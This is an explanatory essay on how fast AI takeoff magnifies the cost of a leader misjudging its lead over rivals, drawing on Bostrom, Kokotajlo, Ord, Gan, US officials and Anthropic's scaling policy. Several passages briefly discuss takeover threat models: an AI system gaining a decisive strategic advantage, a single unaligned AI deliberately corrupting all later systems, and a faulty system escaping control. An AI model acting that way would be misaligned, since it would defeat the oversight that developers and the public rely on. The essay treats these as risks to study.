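# How fast takeoff magnifies the cost of misjudging an AI lead

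## The leader's choice and the two ways to get it wrong

Companies and countries compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and at most times one of them is ahead. Unlike its rivals, the leader can choose between trying to widen the gap and using part of its lead to make its systems safer, for instance by working on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. People who write about AI policy call the second option spending part of the lead. A developer that stops for three months of safety work when it is eight months ahead will still be five months ahead afterward, provided that it was right about the eight months.

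A leader can study the models its rivals have released, but it has to guess at the ones they are still building, so it decides how many months of its lead to spend without knowing how many it has.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said it would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. These rough figures describe two different leads. An American company that slows down reduces its own lead over the others. If it was the front-runner, it also reduces the country's lead over China, but only until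 another American company overtakes it.

Amodei's accounts of what Anthropic has given up before are no more exact. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, quotes him as saying in October that Anthropic likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding its Mythos model back from February to June. Anthropic may well have firmer private estimates, but that phrase doesn't give the exact length of the lead or the share lost.

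People also disagree about how much extra months would reduce the risk. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two of pacing before models reach critical levels of capability, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says he thinks that getting to a very low risk would take many years of slowdown. Even a year or two is longer than a company a few months ahead can slow down alone, which is one reason both men want some form of coordination. A leader acting alone has only a few months to allocate, so a mistake of two or three months is a large share of the total.

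### Months and ratios

An AI lead can be measured in months, as the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability, or as a ratio, as how many times more capable the leader is now on some stated measure. The measure's doubling time connects the two. If capability doubles every six months, a rival six months behind has half the leader's capability. If the doubling time then falls to three months, a rival still six months behind has only a quarter of the leader's capability, while a rival that still has half is only three months behind.

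So when progress speeds up, at least one of the two numbers must change, and which one depends on the source of the extra speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, overlooked this in an argument he published in 2019 and explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). In his toy model, several projects make progress by discovering ideas. Each project discovers them at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can already use, and decides whether to share or hoard each new one. One can measure the front-runner's lead in ideas, by counting how many more it has hoarded than its rival, or in time.

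If every project hoards everything, the lead in ideas grows, because having more ideas means finding more, but the lead in clock time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them increases, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. If the leader instead makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries in-house and gets the other 90 percent from public work that everyone can use, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

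Some arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. A project 90 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 30 ideas a year is three years ahead. If shared progress then runs ten times as fast, the rival gains 300 a year and needs less than four months to cover the same 90 ideas. The leader has lost nothing except time. (A count of ideas is a difference and not a ratio, but it comes apart from the clock for the same reason.)

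Real developers publish some of their work and hoard the rest, so a real lead falls somewhere between these cases. Either way, a company that correctly judged itself six months ahead last year cannot assume it is still six months ahead after progress has sped up, even if it has done nothing wrong since.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes by length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom cared about duration because it limits how people can respond. A legislature can set up a regulator during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one people have to rely on whatever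 they prepared beforehand.

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead used economic output to distinguish slow takeoff from fast. By his definition, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise every growing economy would pass, since output also doubles over any four years that include a year of doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even his "slow" takeoff would feel very fast to the people living through it. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI systems would transform the world before the strongest ones arrived.

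The test fixes its two intervals at four years and one year, so it applies only to growth far faster than any on record. But one can compare how long a doubling takes with how long the previous one took at any speed of growth, so historians' figures can help check how unusual a sudden jump would be. AI Impacts, a research group, has examined estimates of world output going back to one million BC, including an early period when output was growing at a rate that would double it in about 45,000 years.

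The two schemes can classify the same takeoff differently. Bostrom would call a three-year takeoff moderate, while Christiano would call it slow or fast depending on earlier economic growth. Kokotajlo has objected to using economic output as the measure at all, because AI systems might gain strategically important skills before output rises much. Duration is the more useful measure for a leader who is a few months ahead, so here a fast takeoff means one that lasts days to months, and a slow takeoff means one that lasts years or more. Bostrom's moderate class therefore includes both fast and slow takeoffs.

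### Recursive self-improvement

People usually expect a fast takeoff because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It comes in degrees. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient. The most extreme form he describes is a model that builds its own successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He says that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon.

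Bostrom expressed the mechanism as an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. At first the effort comes from human researchers. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so a smarter system also means more effort. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays level, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Recalcitrance could also rise as researchers use up the easy improvements, and if it rises quickly enough, growth slows.

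Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. *Superintelligence 6* questions this, mainly because the argument requires either that crossover, the point at which a system does most of the work of improving itself, is close, or that growth before it is already explosive. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback hardly matters until crossover. The example dates from 2014, before AI systems wrote code that goes into their successors, so it explains crossover better than it shows how far away crossover is now.

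Recursive self-improvement can also make a lead grow as a ratio while it stays constant in months. If each developer's own systems do most of its research and it keeps the results to itself, the developers are like the cars without the wind. The leader stays the same number of months ahead, but as the doubling time shrinks, those months amount to a larger and larger ratio.

### Decisive strategic advantage

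In most industries, a company that falls behind can try to catch up, but in AI it might not get the chance, because the leader could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The leader has one if its advantages in technology and other areas are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition Kaj Sotala quotes in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. A leader with this ability might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail.

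Kokotajlo used history to estimate how long a technological lead someone would need to dominate everyone else. For much of the past, a 30-year lead was probably not enough, but since the Industrial Revolution it probably has been. He conjectured that the required lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If AI brings change 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did, the required lead would fall from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 years. He calls this a guesstimate.

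Kokotajlo later corrected his argument. The speed-up that reduces the lead a project needs also shortens the lead it has, at least if the project produces only a small part of the progress it relies on. Such a project would find it very hard to keep a three-year lead through a takeoff lasting several years. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of takeoff would probably have the lead it needed.

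Sotala, who is considering an advantage held by an AI system rather than by a company or state, thinks the threshold could be even lower. Where attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one crucial skill, such as biological warfare, might be enough even without a fast takeoff. If that is right, overall capability is a poor guide to when a lead becomes decisive, and a leader could misjudge the threshold as well as the size of its lead.

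### The two errors

A leader can overestimate or underestimate its margin. The table uses invented numbers for a case in which the rival keeps up its pace while the leader works on safety.

| Error | What the leader believes | What is true | What it does | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | It is nine months ahead | It is three months ahead | It stops for six months of safety work | A rival passes it and is three months ahead when it resumes |
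| Underestimate | It is three months ahead | It is nine months ahead | It does one month of safety work and hurries on | It releases an unsafe system that it had eight more months to fix |

A leader's wrong belief about its lead does harm only if it changes what the leader does. The overconfident leader in the table would have been fine if it had stopped for two months, and a leader determined to race regardless of its margin would race even with a perfect estimate.

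This section examines the claim that fast compounding makes both slowing too much and rushing more harmful, so the speed of takeoff alone cannot settle which way a leader should lean. A leader that slows too much falls a few months behind whether takeoff is slow or fast, but in a fast takeoff those months can mean a far larger gap in capability, perhaps a decisive one. A leader that rushes releases a flawed system in either case, but in a fast takeoff much more powerful successors may follow before anyone has found the flaw. People who want to guard the lead and people who want to slow down can both cite the speed of takeoff as their reason.

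A standard result from inventory theory, about how much stock a shop should order when it cannot predict demand, gives the number of months the leader should spend on safety. Let o be the harm from each month by which the leader overspends its lead, and u the harm from each month of lead that it could have used for safety and did not. Expected harm is lowest when the leader spends m months, with m chosen so that the probability of its true lead being shorter than m months is u/(o + u). If the two harms are equal, that probability is one half, and the leader should spend its median estimate of the lead. If overspending is three times as harmful, the probability is one quarter, and the leader should spend only as many months as it is 75 percent sure of having.

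If a faster takeoff makes both errors ten times as harmful, the fraction is still a quarter. For the same beliefs about the lead, the best choice stays the same, but the expected harm from getting it wrong is ten times as large. Speed changes the choice only if it makes one error worse by a larger factor than the other, or changes what the leader believes about its lead. This calculation also assumes that every month of error is equally bad, but in a winner-take-all race, losing by a week could be as bad as losing by a year.

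## How compounding turns an error of months into a gap in capability

Suppose a leader's capability doubles every D months, and its rival is on the same growth curve but L months behind. If C₀ is the leader's capability today, its capability t months from now is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/D)

The rival then has the capability the leader had L months earlier, C₀ × 2^((t − L)/D). The leader is therefore 2^(L/D) times as capable as the rival at any date. If the leader misjudges L by e months, it misjudges that ratio by a factor of 2^(e/D).

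A three-month error in estimating an AI lead becomes an error in relative capability of a factor of 1.19 if capability doubles every year, and a factor of 8 if it doubles every month. The doubling times in this section are round numbers chosen for illustration.

### One wrong pause and one wrong release

Suppose a leading AI developer believes it is six months ahead of its rival but is really three months ahead. It pauses capability work for five months to work on safety, expecting to keep a one-month lead. The rival catches up after three months and pulls ahead over the next two.

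| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage if it had been right (1 month ahead) | Rival's actual advantage (2 months ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.12 times |
| 4 months | 1.19 times | 1.41 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 4 times |

If both developers then grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same, so the leader can't recover just by going back to full speed. It has to grow faster than the rival, or the rival has to slow down.

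A leader might believe it is one month ahead when it is really six months ahead. Four months of testing would leave it two months ahead, but it thinks testing would put it three months behind, so it skips the tests and deploys its system. Two months later, a fault is discovered. By then the faulty system, counting any successors it helped train, is 1.12, 1.41 or 4 times as capable as the version the developer could have tested.

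The fault may also have spread. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that recursive self-improvement could give a single unaligned AI the chance to deliberately corrupt all later systems. A developer that finds such a fault late faces a more capable system and may be unable to trust the tools it would use to fix the fault.

The factors match only because both examples run for two months. If capability doubled every four months, a fault that stayed hidden for a year would surface in a system eight times as capable.

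Both examples also keep the error fixed in months while D falls, and their results depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose a leader can always estimate its lead to within a third. If D falls from 12 months to one and the lead shrinks in the same proportion, from six months to half a month, then the largest error shrinks from two months to a sixth of a month, and the factor 2^(e/D) stays at 1.12. Faster compounding makes the mistake worse only if something in the process fails to speed up with it. Plausible candidates include the weeks a board takes to reach a decision and the time an outside team needs to test a model, but AI could speed up some of this work too.

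### When growth accelerates

If capability has a constant doubling time, a three-month lead makes the leader more capable by the same ratio this year and next. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the point with national economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output will still be eight times as large a century later. The ratio changes if the growth rate itself rises over time.

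A simple equation for accelerating growth is

dC/dt = kC²

where k is a constant. Doubling capability makes it grow four times as fast in absolute terms, and twice as fast in percentage terms. The solution is C = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is the date on which the formula reaches infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity. Capability doubles each time the remaining period halves. With 12 months left, the next doubling takes six months, the one after it takes three, and so on.

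Ord describes a mechanism, proposed by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, that would produce this curve. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the AI systems twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

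A follower three months behind on this curve has capability 1/(k(T − t + 3)), so the leader's advantage is

(T − t + 3)/(T − t)

The leader stays three months ahead of the follower, and neither side changes what it is doing, but the gap in capability grows as the singularity approaches. With 12 months left, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower. With three months left it is twice as capable, with one month left four times, and with a quarter of a month left 13 times.

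The capability gap caused by an early mistake therefore keeps growing after the mistake is made. Suppose the overconfident leader from the first example pauses for five months when it has 12 months left on its curve and the rival has 15. When the pause ends, the leader still has 12 months left and the rival has 10, which makes the rival 1.2 times as capable. Nine months later, the leader has three months left and the rival has one, so the rival is three times as capable. With a constant doubling time, the ratio would not have changed after the pause.

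Forethought uses the same equation to argue that a country with a larger economy could outgrow a smaller one under these conditions, at least if they neither trade nor copy each other's technology. The larger economy is further along the curve, so it grows faster, and its share of the total rises toward 100 percent.

The squared term is a modeling choice. Economists often use the more general form dC/dt = kC^r and let r vary. If r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and a fixed lead in months produces a rising ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential and the ratio shrinks. With r = ½, for example, capability rises with the square of time. A leader 12 months in is 1.78 times as capable as a follower nine months in. Two years later, with the same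 three months between them, the leader is only 1.19 times as capable, so the relative gap left by a mistake narrows over time.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI can speed up AI research. It can take over a larger share of research tasks (capability), or produce more research from the same computing power on the tasks it already does (efficiency). Progress accelerates without limit only if capability and efficiency each double more than once whenever total research effort doubles. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do hold up the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

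His central estimates put both returns above 1, though efficiency only barely, and the acceleration happens in 49 percent of his simulations. The model counts the computing power that runs automated researchers but omits an obvious obstacle, any shortage of chips for training and experiments.

Real growth would also have to level off. Ord argues that the limit may come first from what he calls the generation time, which is how long one cycle of AI improving AI takes. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, designing a better training process takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. If the cycle can't get shorter than some minimum, capability can still grow at a rising percentage rate, but it can't reach a singularity.

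Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while the loop was getting shorter, settle into a faster exponential once the loop stopped shortening, and then flatten out near a ceiling. For two developers three months apart, the ratio of their capabilities would rise, hold steady, and then fall. If the doubling time never dropped below one month, the ratio would peak at 2³, or 8, rather than the 13 in the example. Once the leader reached the ceiling, a follower still on the same curve would catch up a few months later. The large ratio would be temporary, and it would do lasting harm only if somebody used the advantage, or a faulty system escaped control, before the follower caught up.

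The early stages could still be dangerous. Ord notes that if self-improvement only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. A three-month lead would then equal 30 months of progress at the old speed, provided the lead was still three months after the speedup.

### The choice of measure

All the ratios so far depend on the scale used to measure capability. Ord illustrates this with chess. Players' Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that a player with twice the strength of another has two-to-one odds of beating them. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, so their strength on the more basic measure has grown exponentially.

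Doubling a player's strength adds about 120 Elo points, whether the player is a beginner or a champion. A program whose strength doubles every year therefore gains about 120 points a year, and a rival that stays two months behind stays about 20 points behind. On any index that rises by the same number of points each year, a lead of a fixed number of months is a constant gap in points.

If strength doubled every four months instead, the two-month gap would be 60 points, and with monthly doubling it would be 240. Monthly doubling is 12 times as fast as yearly doubling and makes the gap 12 times as large. A faster race therefore still makes the mistake larger on the Elo scale, but the gap grows in proportion to the speed rather than curving steeply upward.

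When growth accelerates, the widening gap is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale. In the example that ended with a ratio of 13, the lead can be measured in doublings, which is a logarithmic scale like Elo. It still widens, from 0.3 doublings with 12 months left to 1, then 2, and finally 3.7. Relatedly, Ord proves that if a measure of capability reaches a singularity, its logarithm reaches one on the same date.

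Other changes of scale can remove even a singularity. Ord's example is the average time between mistakes, which goes to infinity as a system approaches perfect reliability, while the percentage of correct answers goes to 100. A system that fails at one step in 1,000 is ten times as good by the first measure as one that fails at one in 100, and 0.9 percentage points better by the second. If a person checks each step, the difference may hardly matter. On a 500-step job where any mistake is fatal, the less reliable system almost never finishes, while the other finishes about six times in ten.

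Both numbers are correct, and which one matters depends on what the leader or its rival wants to do with the system. For the ratios to support the claim that errors do more harm, outcomes must depend on something like a ratio. Evidence for that has to come from facts about markets, weapons or research, not from the arithmetic.

A published model of takeoff shows how much can happen late on a scale that can't run off to infinity. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan scores capability from 0 to 1. Zero is an AI that automates the engineering side of machine learning, and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. His equation is

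dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the score, K is the developer's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of K that goes to capability research. The exponent ε is ½, so four times the computing power doubles the pace. φ(F) represents AI's help with AI research and rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1.

With these settings the whole takeoff lasts 18 months, but the score reaches one half only after about 15. A developer three months behind at the end is therefore only halfway up the scale. Gan's equation, applied to earlier dates with the same constants, puts a three-month lead at about 4 percent of the scale when the leader is three months into takeoff and about 20 percent at 15 months. Gan calls the numbers illustrative. He took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed the tenfold rise, so the model works out the consequences of a fast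 takeoff but is not evidence that one will happen.

### Fewer chances to correct the estimate

Speed can also hurt a leader by leaving less time to correct a wrong estimate, and this harm doesn't depend on the scale. People have to notice evidence that the estimate is wrong, decide what to do and then do it. Suppose one round of this takes two months, and some dangerous ability, such as running a research laboratory without human help, is three doublings away. If capability doubles every year, the developer has 36 months, or 18 rounds, before its system has the ability. If it doubles every four months, the developer has six rounds. If it doubles every month, the developer has three months, enough for one and a half rounds.

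The date on which an AI system acquires a given ability doesn't depend on how people score that ability, so switching from a ratio to an index of equal steps makes no difference here. A leader that stops with a true lead of six months has three two-month rounds before a rival on the same curve draws level, whether capability doubles every year or every month. Faster progress reduces the number of rounds only if it also shortens the time the rival needs to catch up. Kokotajlo's three-year lead, which shrinks to less than four months when shared progress runs ten times as fast, would go from 18 rounds to one full round.

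In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to pause while one is six months ahead, and calculates how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly restarted. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips, so the follower would need only 8.6 months if it restarted after one year and 5.7 months if it restarted after two.

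The leader is safe if it can detect the follower's restart and resume its own work before the follower catches up. An inspection system that raises the alarm after ten months meets that condition on the first day of the pause, but a year later the same alarm comes after the follower has overtaken the leader. A leader that still relied on its initial estimate of its margin, even a careful one, would by then be overestimating it.

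The loss is probably worse for a leader that rushes. Companies learn about faults partly from systems that are capable enough to cause trouble but too weak to cause a disaster. Ord warns that self-improvement would make the jump between releases larger, removing society's chance to learn from the harm these intermediate systems cause. If capability doubles monthly and a developer releases a model every four months, each model is 16 times as capable as the one before. If capability doubles yearly, each model is 1.26 times as capable, so the last model's faults are a much better guide to the next model's.

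Waiting can also make a correction less effective when it finally comes. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulates two rival economic blocs for the research organisation RAND, tracking the gaps between them in technology, in how widely they use it and in hardware. In some runs copying and other balancing forces close the gap. In others the leader's gains pay for further gains and the gap keeps growing. A follower gets much more from acting while the gap is small, and once AI is rapidly improving itself, intervention generally does little. Sytsma suggests that the window for action may be shorter than ordinary policy cycles. For a leader that has paused too long and become the follower, the first months after being overtaken would then be the valuable ones. (The model assumes that AI systems work as intended, so it has no bearing on the leader that released a faulty one.)

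### When the two sides are not on one curve

The worked examples assume that the rival follows the same path as the leader, only later. Real followers also copy some of the leader's work, and Forethought regards this as the most serious objection to the idea that accelerating growth lets a leader pull away. The leader has to make discoveries, while followers can study its products or train their own models on its outputs. Forethought thinks a leading country could prevent this copying only with a large and well-coordinated effort.

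Gan includes copying in his model, and it changes the result of the wrong pause. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by closing a fixed share of the gap each month. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower slows down as it approaches. If u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops, then

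catch-up time / lead in months = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With no copying, u is close to zero and catching up takes as long as the lead, as in the examples. If the follower gets 80 percent of its progress from copying, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the lead, so a follower six months behind needs about 12 months.

If the same 80 percent applied to the leader that was three months ahead and stood still for five, the rival would need about six months to draw level. The leader would still be ahead when it resumed, despite having overestimated its lead by a factor of two. But Gan inferred the share that comes from copying from a lead and a catch-up time that the AI Futures Project had proposed, and didn't measure it directly. With a lead of four months instead of six, the share would be 94 percent, and with eight months it would be 58 percent.

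The share could also change during takeoff. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would drop sharply once a country was a few months ahead in an intelligence explosion. AI systems would do the sensitive work, so no human employee would know enough to pass anything on, and the leader would be better at stopping cyberattacks. This is conjecture, and the commenter doesn't account for what rivals can learn from products on sale. If it is right, a follower that had depended on copying would fall further behind in months as well as in capability.

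A leader can also be overtaken and still finish first. In one of Gan's cases, the follower breaks the agreement on the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits out the full term. Once the follower passes the leader's frozen level, it has nobody left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the pace the leader would manage at the same capability. The leader restarts with three years' worth of additional chips and reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead is decisive in this case only if the follower can use it before either side reaches the top.

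## The case for guarding the lead

People who want an AI leader to guard its lead worry that a rival could do lasting harm even if it is ahead for only a few months, by using that time to make its position permanent. They reason that a developer that rushes may release a faulty system, but can often withdraw it, repair it or defend against it with better ones. If a developer or country slows too much, however, it may lose to a rival with the power to stop it from ever catching up. Any pause carries some risk of this because the leader doesn't know exactly how long its lead is, so they conclude that it should slow little or not at all.

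The rule from inventory theory leads to a similar conclusion. If each month of overspending does 19 times as much harm as a month of lead left unspent, the leader should spend only as many months as it is 95 percent sure it has. A leader that thinks it is probably six months ahead, but sees a one-in-20 chance that its rival has secretly caught up, should spend none.

In a winner-take-all race, the leader has to consider how much each month it pauses for safety work raises its chance of losing. If its true lead is equally likely to be any length from zero to 12 months, each month of pause adds about eight percentage points to its chance of being overtaken. If it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster caused by its own system, a month of safety work is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of that disaster by roughly eight points, which is a large reduction for one month. If it considers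 a rival's victory a quarter as bad, a reduction of about two points is enough. The case for guarding the lead is therefore strongest for people who expect permanent harm from a rival's victory and little benefit from a month of safety work.

### Bostrom's front-runner

Bostrom gave the best-known reason to think that victory could be permanent. In *Superintelligence* he compared the length of the takeoff with the length of the lead. If takeoff lasts a few weeks and the nearest rival is several months behind, the first project finishes before the second begins, and for a while nobody else has anything close to its superintelligent system. If takeoff lasts decades, a rival several months behind goes through it almost alongside the leader, and neither is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate.

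A front-runner with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to stop every competing project. Bostrom calls the possible result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If takeoff lasts only a few weeks, a leader that pauses a month too long just before it starts could let a rival take this position, although the same pause a year earlier might have done it little harm.

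Bostrom was describing a danger, not recommending a race. He worried that competition would lead projects to neglect safety, and he favoured collaboration. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the prospect he described can encourage racing whether or not anyone could achieve such an advantage. A government only has to believe that its rival might achieve it.

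### The argument in Washington

David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House "AI czar", used the argument in June 2026 against people who want an AI regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as saying the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "really, every month counts."

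By Sacks's own figures, a single two-month review would leave the United States at least four months ahead. His argument is stronger against repeated reviews. If every new model had to wait two months before work on its successor could start, the delays would erase the lead after three to five models. A review that delayed only the public release, while training continued, would reduce the lead much less. Sacks also doubts that the delay would achieve much, because he sees very little evidence for the catastrophe that regulators want to prevent.

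In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for front-end coding, and Sacks warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A country that believes it is more than six months ahead should not expect to trail on any important skill, so the result was at least a reason to check the estimate, even though first place on one leaderboard doesn't establish a general lead in AI.

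Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, went further on 8 September 2026. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* quotes him as saying there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. In NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, he adds that the United States can't pause and China won't.

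If China merely drew level for a month, the United States could respond. For Bessent's conclusion to hold, China's advantage must keep growing, or China must be able to use it before the United States recovers. Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A rival that isn't racing can still overtake a leader that has stopped, but it will probably take longer.

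Bessent does make some allowance for safety. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported that, also in September, he told a House committee the administration wanted to maintain "the optimal growth rate" by dealing with innovation and security together. In November he described a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models and communicate about serious incidents. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. He seems willing to accept safety measures as long as they don't reduce the lead much.

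### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) gives a fuller account of how a national lead might grow by contrasting two scenarios. In one, the US government tightens its controls on exports of advanced chips and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't have the equivalent of a new American model until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, the controls remain leaky and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China also puts its models to work faster in its economy and armed forces.

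Anthropic expects computing power to determine who leads. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more efficient algorithms. As models do more of the research, they also help build better models. According to an analysis of chipmakers' plans that the company cites, China's Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If that is right, Nvidia's output will go from 25 times Huawei's to 50 times in a year.

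Sacks and Bessent argue against slowing down. Anthropic's proposal is to lengthen the lead by holding China back, partly for the sake of safety. When two countries are neck and neck, it argues, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A longer lead would also leave more months to spend on safety, which makes the paper compatible with Amodei's later calls for pacing. (Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that stop rivals from copying its models.)

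Anthropic doesn't accept the argument in its strongest form. It thinks the word "race" falsely implies a finish line, after which one side has conclusively won. It also thinks that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more widely. A country that fell behind in such a contest could still recover. But Anthropic also expects people to look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, and it describes a cycle in which a lead attracts allies, customers and talent that extend it. One side could therefore keep falling further behind even if the contest never ends.

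### The same reasoning in company rules

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It dropped that unconditional commitment in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

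The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide standard. It promises much less for models that could double the speed of AI progress. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Its unconditional promises are therefore weakest at about the point where a fast takeoff might begin.

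Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the main text of the policy, Anthropic says it has adopted commitments, set out in an appendix, that aim to keep it in line with the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

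If the rule for pausing depends on the size of a developer's lead, the developer has to apply it using its own estimate of that lead. A developer that underestimates its lead will conclude that the rule allows it to carry on, and one that overestimates its lead may pause when the lead is too small. The condition about rivals' behaviour is no easier to apply, since the developer has to judge what rivals are doing inside their laboratories.

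How much changed in February is debatable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if others didn't. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports another justification for the change, which doesn't depend on the lead. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger expensive protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to make that declaration.

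Two later revisions left the basic arrangement in place. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is consistent with these rules, whether or not they required it.

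In its 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This rule depends on what a rival releases, not on how far ahead anyone is. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed. It also promised to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

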